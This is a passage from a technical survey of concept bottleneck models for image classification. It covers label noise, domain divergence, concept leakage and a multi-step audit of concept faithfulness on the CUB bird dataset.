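With the limit, learned concepts beat random ones in the first four rows, though only narrowly for the label-free model on CUB. In the last row, random concepts beat the label-free model by 15 points. This is probably because the ResNet-18 had already learned to tell the 200 species apart, so even a random direction through its vectors separates some species from others. The head can also use a different five of the 512 random directions for each species. Averaged over limits from 5 to 30, random concepts reached 73.4% on this network, within 2.4 points of VLG-CBM.

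Limiting the number of effective concepts (NEC) does help with charts that show only the longest bars. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class in a label-free model trained without a limit, and 49% of its predictions on CUB changed. The same step changed 0.12% of predictions for VLG-CBM with an NEC of 5.

Even with five concepts per class, a model can use thousands of concepts for a single image. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) counts a concept as active if its score for the image isn't 0 and it has a nonzero weight for at least one class. By this count, VLG-CBM at an NEC of 5 uses an average of 3,019 of its 4,300 concepts per ImageNet image. A chart comparing two classes needs only about ten bars, but the full set of probabilities depends on all the active concepts.

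Schrodi and colleagues' own design, the unsupervised concept bottleneck model, instead limits the number of concepts used per image. It finds recurring directions in a trained network's vectors and scores how closely each image's vector matches each direction. It then subtracts a learned offset from each score, keeps the k highest results and sets the rest to 0. On ImageNet, the model used an average of 42 out of 3,000 concepts per image and was 79.3% accurate, compared with 80.9% for the original network. When they lowered k, accuracy fell quickly with random directions but stayed high with the discovered ones.

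This is better evidence that the directions reflect something the network has learned. The directions have no names, though, so users see image crops that strongly activate them. In a sample of 100 concepts, the crops for 12 showed a mixture of unrelated things. GPT-4o named many of the concepts well but described others poorly, especially abstract ones, and Schrodi and colleagues had to correct some names by hand.

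Arranging classes in a tree can also limit the number of concepts used in each decision. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) first group similar classes, then give each branching point its own short list of concepts. A prediction depends mainly on the concepts along one path, so a vehicle concept such as "doors" has little influence on a decision between two cats. They report that random concepts gain less accuracy in this design than in a flat bottleneck. But each branching point is still a linear classifier on the network's vector, so its concepts can also have wrong names.

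### Concept images unlike the task's images

Schmalwasser and colleagues identify two causes of wrong names, one for each of the two usual sources of concept labels. The first affects models that learn concepts from another dataset. A concept layer may detect stripes perfectly in close-ups of fabric but miss them on birds, because the network represents the two kinds of image differently.

They adapt a bound from research on transferring classifiers between datasets:

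error on the task ≤ error on the concept dataset + ½ d̂ + Ω + λ

The divergence d̂ measures how different the two sets of images look to the network. Ω allows for the limited number of samples, and λ is the combined error of the best single concept layer for both datasets. To estimate d̂, they train a simple classifier to tell from the network's vectors which dataset an image belongs to. If it is wrong for a share ε of the images, then

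d̂ ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

When the classifier does no better than chance, ε is 0.5 and d̂ is 0. When it is always right, d̂ is 2 and the bound guarantees nothing, because it exceeds 1, the largest possible error for scores between 0 and 1.

The estimate is therefore more useful for ranking concept datasets than for predicting an error. Its advantage is that it needs no concept labels on the task's images. Across pairs of synthetic datasets, it correlated at above 0.9 with the gap between a concept layer's error on its own dataset's images and its error on the other dataset's. With CUB and Broden, a collection of images with concept labels, the correlation was above 0.85. Both figures include datasets paired with themselves, where the divergence is close to 0, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

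The bound also requires λ to be small, which means that one linear layer must be able to detect the concept in both datasets. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat λ as negligible because the concept means the same thing in both, but a shared meaning doesn't guarantee that such a layer exists.

### Label errors that follow the network's features

Labelling the task's own images with a vision-language model avoids the first problem but introduces errors in the labels. For example, if the model labels every image that contains water as "boat", a concept layer trained on those labels will learn to give images of water a high "boat" score.

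Write δ_k for the assigned label of concept k minus the true one. The layer trained on the assigned labels is also the best one for the true labels if and only if

E[δ_k(x) · z_j(x)] = 0

for every concept k and every entry z_j of the network's vector. This is the orthogonality condition. At the end of training, the average of (score − assigned label) · z_j is 0. Replacing the assigned labels with the true ones adds the average of δ_k · z_j, so the layer is still optimal only if that average is also 0. The proof assumes a linear layer with a suitable output function and loss, and training that reaches the optimum.

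For yes-or-no labels, the condition does not quite imply Schmalwasser and colleagues' conclusion that random mistakes do no harm because they cancel out. If someone flips 25% of the labels at random, δ_k averages −0.25 when the concept is present and +0.25 when it is absent, so it correlates with any feature that tracks the concept. The layer learns to output 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 1 and 0. These scores are still on the correct sides of 0.5, so the name remains right even though the condition fails.

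### The Elements experiment

To measure the damage, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. A network first learned to recognise the objects in images containing several. The task was then to classify images of a single object into 36 classes, so random guessing would be right 2.8% of the time.

Each concept layer was tested with two heads. One was trained, as in ordinary use, and the other applied the correct rule from concepts to classes. The second head could predict classes accurately only if the scores measured the concepts they were named after.

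| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Trained head | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Out-of-domain images, such as abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% of labels flipped | 98% | 100% | 98% |
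| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained head was almost always right, even when the rule showed that the concept names were badly wrong. The out-of-domain concept layer would also have passed a test on its own images, where it was 98% accurate. The concept layer in the first row is also linear, but its names are right because it learned from correct labels on the right images, so linearity itself is not the problem.

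In the last row, 85% of the concept predictions were right but the rule barely beat guessing. This can happen when a model gets most concepts right but misses at least one present concept in every image. For example, three shapes, three colours and four textures make 36 classes, and each image has three concepts present and seven absent. A model that always answered "absent" would be 70% accurate. A model whose only errors were missing one present concept in half of the images and two in the other half would be 85% accurate, but a rule that required all three concepts would fail on every image.

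A concept layer trained mostly on "absent" labels gives a low score even when the concept is present, so a rule that picks the highest-scoring colour can consistently pick the wrong one. Something like this probably happened here. Schmalwasser and colleagues report that Grounding DINO had trouble detecting these concepts, perhaps because it learned from natural photographs rather than geometric shapes on a white background, although it labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly.

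The second row has the opposite pattern, with poor concept accuracy and a nearly perfect rule. This suggests that the rule compares scores with each other instead of checking each one against a threshold. If every score is too high by the same amount, many absent concepts count as present, but the right shape, colour and texture still have the highest scores. An auditor should therefore report accuracy separately for images with and without each concept, and include a ranking measure such as AUC.

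### Two measures that mislead

Schmalwasser and colleagues also compared the direction of each learned concept with a reference direction, obtained by training on the task images with true labels. They measured similarity by the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine was 0.96 for the first row of the table and 0.47 for the out-of-domain images. It was only 0.02 for both the concept layer trained on Grounding DINO's labels and the one trained on flipped labels, although the latter's concept predictions were 98% accurate.

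Perpendicular directions can give identical scores. If the two entries of z are always equal, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same score on every image, yet their cosine is 0. A network's vectors often occupy only part of the available space, and the component of a concept direction outside that part has no effect on its scores. Comparing scores over many images avoids this problem. Another limitation is that the reference directions came from the same training method as the first four concept layers, which may explain much of the difference between the two groups.

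The other misleading measure is the correlation between the label errors and the network's features, which should be low if the errors are harmless. The average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. On this basis, Schmalwasser and colleagues call Grounding DINO the preferred source of labels. With the correct rule, however, Grounding DINO had the worst result, and DINOv3 had the best despite having the highest correlation.

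The differences are small, and a correlation doesn't measure the size of the errors. If a detector never finds a concept, δ_k is −1 on every image that has it and 0 on the rest. The errors then correlate with each feature exactly as strongly as the concept does, with the sign reversed. If no single feature correlates strongly with the concept, all of these correlations are low, even though the labels contain no information about the concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues say that names are wrong when errors are both large and correlated, so ranking by correlation alone omits error size from their criterion.

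### Testing the names directly

A direct test is to check whether the named thing is in the image, as *CFM* (2026) does with everyday photographs. For each photograph, the language model GPT-5 mini judged whether each of the ten highest-scoring concepts was present. It did the same for ten concepts drawn at random from the same list, because a list of common things would often be right by chance. With the paper's new method, the highest-scoring concepts were judged present 42.8 percentage points more often than the random ones.

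The judge would also need to look at photographs where a concept's score is low, because testing only the highest scores can't reveal missed concepts, which were the main problem with Grounding DINO on Elements. Comparing each score with the labels for other concepts helps too. If the score for "red head" follows the labels for "red breast" more closely than the labels for "red head", the name is wrong, even if the score looks accurate by itself.

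*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) treats automatically generated concept names as hypotheses. GPT-4.1 names a direction found in a network, then labels up to 1,000 images, chosen evenly across classes, for that concept. A new concept layer learns from those labels. In VLG-CBM, by contrast, the detector searches each training image only for concepts listed for the image's true class. A concept listed for a single species can then have positive labels only on that species, so the model may learn to score the species rather than the named concept.

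Automatic labels can share the blind spots of the model that produced them, so people still need to check some of the names. *AnyBottle* (2026) notes that people can feasibly check a few dozen concepts but not thousands, which is a reason to keep the list short. A reviewer who knows the subject may also notice a correctly named concept that shouldn't matter for the task, such as a background that happens to be common for one class.

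## A worked audit on the CUB bird dataset

Testing whether a "yellow wing" score follows yellow wings requires photographs labelled with both the colour and the position of the wing, which CUB provides. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) used the dataset to trace the sources of accuracy in concept bottleneck and concept embedding models. They examined what the concepts can support, what bypasses the scores, how class information gets into the scores, and whether the scores respond to the right part of the bird.

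### Labels per species and labels per image

Each of CUB's 11,788 photographs has labels from one paid online worker, who recorded which of 312 attributes the bird had and rated each answer from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definite). The dataset also marks the positions of 15 body parts.

Most concept models use a version of CUB that Koh and colleagues prepared. For each attribute, they took the majority label across a species' photographs and applied it to all of them. They then dropped attributes that few of the 200 species had, which left 112.

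Each species has its own fixed list of 112 concept labels. If most photographs of a species show a yellow wing, a photograph with the wing hidden also gets the label "yellow wing", and so does one of a brown-winged female. A model that recognises the species can therefore predict every label correctly without detecting any of the concepts in the photograph.

### Step 1: what the concepts can support

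The per-species and per-image labels agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs. A detector that reproduced the per-image labels exactly would therefore be about 82% accurate against the per-species labels, but the bottleneck and embedding models in the audit reach about 95%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that accuracy well above 82% is possible only by predicting what is typical of the species. That is a little too strong, because the majority vote that produced the per-species labels also corrects some of the workers' mistakes, and a detector more accurate than a single worker would agree with the vote more often.

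Worker uncertainty explains little of the mismatch. Keeping only the answers with the highest certainty, about 55% of all answers, raises agreement to 84%. Hidden body parts can't be the main cause either. They make workers miss attributes that are labeled present for the species, but in 64% to 65% of the disagreements the worker saw an attribute that is labeled absent.

Agreement is much lower for "present" labels, which matter most in a chart. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 attributes in photographs where the species label for the attribute is "present". The worker had recorded the attribute in only 57.5% of them. Overall agreement is higher because most labels are "absent".

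Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the per-image concept labels alone, without any images. The best one identified the species in 37.5% of the test photographs, while widely used bottleneck and embedding models exceed 70%. Per-species labels would be useless for this test, because looking up a species' list of labels gives the species every time.

They treat 37.5% as the centre of a reference band, not as a limit. Suppose two species differ only in wing colour, and workers report the colour wrongly in 20% of photographs. A classifier that receives only the labels can be right at most 80% of the time, but a model that uses the wing colour in the photograph could always be right. A score can also express how yellow a wing is, which a yes-or-no label can't. So an accuracy of 70% doesn't prove that a model fails to use its concepts, but a gap of more than 30 points needs an explanation.

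### Step 2: how much bypasses the scores

To measure the bypass, Saralajew and colleagues froze each trained model and fitted new linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the species. One probe received only the concept scores, another received the scores rounded to 0 or 1, and a third, for embedding models, received the concept embeddings. They then calculated three gaps:

bypass gap = model's own accuracy − accuracy from scores

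encoding gap = accuracy from scores − accuracy from rounded scores

embedding gap = accuracy from embeddings − accuracy from scores

The table gives accuracy in per cent and the gaps in percentage points, averaged over three training runs.

| Labels | Model | Own | Scores | Rounded | Embeddings | Bypass gap | Encoding gap | Embedding gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| per species | embedding | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 | 7.2 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
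| per species | bottleneck | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | – | 3.6 | 0.6 | – |
| per image | embedding | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 | 15.3 | 13.5 | 16.3 |
| per image | bottleneck | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | – | 1.0 | 5.1 | – |

With per-image labels, the embedding model's scores account for 52 of its 67 points of accuracy, and its embeddings contain the rest.

Saralajew and colleagues warn against comparing the two models' bypass gaps directly. The bottleneck model's head was trained with the rest of the network, while the probe was trained afterwards on frozen scores, so part of the gap may come from this difference in training. A plain bottleneck model has no bypass, so its whole gap of 3.6 points must be an error of the method. Rounding another audited model's scores raised the probe's accuracy by about 3 points, and since rounding can't add information, this suggests an error of similar size. The embedding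 model's gap of 7.2 points is therefore only modest evidence of a bypass, while a gap of 15.3 points is strong evidence.

A small gap wouldn't show that a model uses its scores, because the probe only tests whether the scores contain enough information to match the model's accuracy. A model could have such scores and still predict from its embeddings. The Sidechannel Independence Score tests this more directly by freezing the side channel in the model itself. In another more direct test, Saralajew and colleagues rounded the embedding model's scores and picked the species whose list of 112 labels differed from them in the fewest places. This matched the model's own prediction for 79.5% of the photographs, so for about one in five the model chose a species other than the one its scores fit best.

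The encoding gaps show how much class information is in the decimals of the scores. With per-species labels, the decimals contain almost none, but rounding the scores doesn't make them safe because the 0s and 1s still identify the species. With per-image labels, the embedding model loses 13.5 points. Its concept accuracy of 80% doesn't reveal a problem, but the average AUC of its scores is only 67%.

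### Step 3: how class information enters the scores

Class information can also leak into the scores themselves. Saralajew and colleagues identify four ways for it to get in:

- Receptive field: each feature of a standard network depends on most or all of the image, so a wing-colour score can draw on the beak or the background.
- Shared features: all concepts are computed from the same vector, which encourages the network to learn features that help with many concepts at once.
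- Norm-dependent scoring: a score is the product of two vector lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so a longer feature vector pushes many scores up together.
- Task supervision: in joint training, the class error also adjusts the scores.

The audit used a model with swappable parts. The model scores each concept by the highest cosine similarity between a learned concept vector and the features at each image position. A linear probe then predicts the species from the frozen scores alone, so no version can bypass them. The versions used either ResNet50, a standard image network, or BagNet-33, BagNet-17 or BagNet-9, whose features each depend on a patch 33, 17 or 9 pixels across. All versions learned from per-species labels.

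| Network | Features | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | separate | concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| ResNet50 | shared | concepts only | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| BagNet-33 | separate | concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-33 | shared | concepts only | 77.2% | 20.6% |
| BagNet-33 | separate | joint | 70.6% | 55.0% |
| BagNet-17 | separate | concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
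| BagNet-9 | separate | concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The receptive field makes the largest difference. When features are computed from only 33-pixel patches, species accuracy falls from 72% to 43%. Joint training then raises species accuracy to 55%, while concept accuracy drops by almost 20 points, as one would expect if training on the class error makes the scores match their named concepts less closely.

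Sharing features lowered species accuracy in this ablation, so the result doesn't show that sharing adds class information. Saralajew and colleagues attribute the drop to the cosine, because one shared vector can't point towards two different concept vectors at once.

Their evidence that vector length carries class information comes from a separate experiment and is weaker than they suggest. In a standard bottleneck model, restricting the scores to cosines cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%. But every row of the table also uses cosines, and the ResNet50 with shared features still reaches 64.7%. The drop may have more to do with the narrow range of the scores. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, which corresponds to a probability between 0.27 and 0.73, and a head trained in the usual way may have trouble with such small differences.

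Saralajew and colleagues point out that the most constrained model's 43% is close to the 37.5% that the annotations support. With per-image labels, the same design reaches 25%, which they also count as inside the band. The match isn't very informative, because they never say how wide the band is, and a series that runs from 72% down to 16% has to pass close to 37.5% somewhere. They also acknowledge that swapping the network changes more than the receptive field. A weaker network would lose legitimate evidence as well as the illegitimate kind, and very small patches can't show a shape or a pattern.

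### Step 4: whether the scores follow visible evidence

A score computed from small patches can still come from the wrong patch. In BagNet-33, one can trace each score exactly to the patch that produced it. Saralajew and colleagues counted how often the centre of that patch lay within about 34 pixels (15% of the image width) of the body part named in the concept. They used only concepts that were present and detected by the model, and whose body part was visible.

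| Part named in the concept | Per-species labels | Per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| body | 18% | 46% |
| wing | 21% | 39% |
| tail | 1% | 8% |
| leg | 3% | 4% |

A circle of that size covers about 7% of the image, so the results for tails and legs are no better than a random guess. With per-species labels, the model mostly predicts body, wing and tail concepts from the bird's head, because the head is the best clue to the species and the species determines every label. Per-image labels weaken this shortcut, since a wing's label then varies between photographs of the same species, but the improvement is limited. In a stricter test, the peak was closer to its own part than to another part described by the same attribute, such as the same colour, in 52% of cases with per-species labels and 57% with per-image labels, where chance is 50%.

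The occlusion test, which works for any model, blurs the part named in a concept and compares the drop in the concept's score with the drop from blurring a random area or an unrelated part. The BagNet-33 model's scores, which run from −1 to 1, fell by an average of 0.44 for the named part, 0.08 for a random area and 0.28 for an unrelated part. Blurring the named part lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.76 and those of all other concepts by 0.14. The embedding model's scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by 0.034 for the named part, 0.017 for a random area and 0.031 for an unrelated part. Yet blurring the named part changed the embedding model's predicted species in 19% of cases, even though the displayed scores hardly moved.

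The small drops in score understate how much the embedding model's detectors respond. When a score falls from 0.999 to 0.98, its logit falls from 6.9 to 3.9. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test using logits in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*. In their embedding model, removing the named part lowered the logit more than removing an area of similar size elsewhere on the bird in 68% of cases, which is only modestly above the 50% expected from a detector with no preference.

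Earlier work found the same lack of selectivity. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, propose three measures. Locality leakage is the largest change in a score that one can cause by altering only pixels outside the concept's region. Locality intervention is the largest difference in score between two images with the same true label for the concept. Locality masking compares the average change in a score when one blacks out the concept's own region with the change when one blacks out the region of an unrelated concept. The masking results on CUB were:

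| Model | Own region masked | Unrelated region masked |
|---|---|---|
| bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| label-free bottleneck | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| ProbCBM, an embedding model with uncertainty | 0.008 | 0.007 |

In one example, the score for tail colour stayed the same after the tail was removed. Raman and colleagues recommend the two embedding models, which did better on synthetic images in the leakage test. On CUB there is little reason to prefer them, because their scores change less when either an unrelated region or the relevant one is removed.

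An audit can also change a part of the bird instead of hiding it. Bader and colleagues generated 38,400 realistic images of CUB species with one attribute swapped, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. People identified the new attribute in 94% of cases, the embedding model in 46% and the joint bottleneck model in 34%. The bottleneck model still predicted the old attribute in 46% of cases.

A model that predicts "absent" more often will detect fewer new attributes but also falsely detect fewer old ones, so the detection rates that Bader and colleagues call worse than chance are better averaged with the success rates on old attributes. The average is 66% for the embedding model and 44% for the bottleneck model, where guessing would give 50%. Training the joint model on per-image labels raises its average only to 47%. The images are synthetic, which may explain some of the errors but is unlikely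 to explain a preference for the old colour.

### Models that try to look in the right place

*On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song et al., 2024) introduced the position test that the audit adapts. The test uses a saliency method to find the point that most affects a concept's score, draws a 90-by-90-pixel box around it, and checks whether the named part is inside. The concept trustworthiness score is the share of boxes that contain the part. Standard bottleneck models scored between 11.7% and 26.2% on eight networks. In one photograph, the probability of "grey forehead" fell only from 86.4% to 82.7% when the bird's head was removed. The paper's own model, which compares small regions with learned examples of body parts, scored between 42.4% and 70.5%.

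Two remedies from 2026 build a map of the evidence into the model. One of them, *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), computes a map for each concept and combines it with a summary of the whole image to get the scores. On CUB, its concept accuracy was 83.7%, compared with 69.4% for a post-hoc bottleneck, and it was the only one of three models whose predictions improved when someone corrected its concepts. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested the maps by keeping only the highlighted areas of an image, which lowered the class probability by an average of 4.2%, compared with 7.9% for the post-hoc model.

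That test shows whether a map preserves the prediction, so a "yellow wing" map that highlights the bird's head could still pass. When Yan and colleagues compared SL-CBM's evidence with the marked body parts, SL-CBM scored 24.3% on the trustworthiness test, while a sequential bottleneck model with no maps scored 56.2%.

Yan and colleagues propose the evidence-aligned concept bottleneck model, EA-CBM, which trains with marked regions but afterwards needs only the image. Each concept has a value at every position of a 16-by-16 grid, and its logit is the average of these values. A linear head scores each class by adding the concepts' contributions and a bias, with each concept measured relative to its training average. Because every step after the grid is linear, one can divide the contribution of "yellow wing" among the positions in the image.

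Three extra training terms use the marked regions. One matches the features of the wing region to the wing concept, and another raises the concept's values inside the region and lowers them outside it. The third requires removing the wing to lower the logit more than removing a similar area elsewhere.

On CUB, the model scored 98.4% on the trustworthiness test, compared with 17.8% for the same model without the extra terms. Species accuracy was about 86% in both cases. Marked regions and concept labels for only 200 training photographs were enough for 85.5%. The test is lenient because a 90-by-90-pixel box covers 16% of the image and the model had trained on the same kind of markings. The third term is also necessary. With only the first two, the score was already 98.2%, but removing the named part lowered the logit more than removing another area in only 67% of cases, compared with 96% with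 all three. The features at one position of a deep network can include information from elsewhere in the image, so a map may peak on the wing while the evidence comes partly from the bird's head.

A concept score can be wrong even when it is based on the right part of the photograph. The model's mean average precision for CUB's concepts is only 32.1%, though this was the best of the models compared. This metric measures how well the scores rank photographs with a concept above those without it. Noisy labels and rare attributes probably explain part of the low result.

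The trustworthiness score also varies a lot between studies. The model that Huang and colleagues proposed scored at least 42.4% in their own tests but 27.6% in those of Yan and colleagues, while standard bottleneck models scored at most 26.2% in the first study and more than 50% in the second. The two groups used different networks, saliency methods and labels, so scores are comparable only within one study.

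### What CUB can't settle

When a score disagrees with a CUB label, either may be wrong. Only one worker labelled each photograph, which isn't enough to tell which is wrong, so the audit can't show how accurate a model would be if its concept scores perfectly reflected the concepts. Better labels might raise the 37.5% considerably. The audit also can't show whether the extra accuracy is harmless in Espinosa Zarlenga's sense, because Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections.

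Birds are also an unusually hard case because the parts of a species nearly always occur together, so any one part predicts the others. In tests by Yan and colleagues, the concept embedding model scored 47% on CUB, but 78% on synthetic birds with freely combined parts and 87% on faces. An auditor of a medical model should therefore repeat the steps on medical images instead of relying on these numbers.

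### Reading one "yellow wing" bar

Suppose a bottleneck model trained on per-species labels gives a photograph a score of 0.9 for "yellow wing". With a weight of 3.0, the bar is +2.7. The auditor blurs parts of the photograph and records the score again. The figures are invented but follow the pattern of the audit:

| Photograph | Score | Bar |
|---|---|---|
| original | 0.90 | +2.7 |
| wing blurred | 0.85 | +2.55 |
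| bird's head blurred | 0.40 | +1.2 |

The first step shows that the score was trained to predict whether most photographs of the species show a yellow wing, so 0.9 may count as correct even if the wing is hidden in this one. The second step shows that the +2.7 did enter the logit, because a plain bottleneck model has no side channel. An embedding model wouldn't guarantee even that. The third step gives a reason to suspect that the score depends on more than the wing, since the network processes the whole bird and can recognise the species before it scores the wing. Blurring parts of the image confirms this, as the wing accounts for 0.15 of the bar and the bird's head for 1.5.

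A more accurate name for this bar would be "looks like a species with yellow wings". If a birdwatcher sees that the wing is brown and sets the score to 0, the logit falls by 2.7, but most of that drop comes from removing evidence from the bird's head, which the birdwatcher had no reason to doubt.
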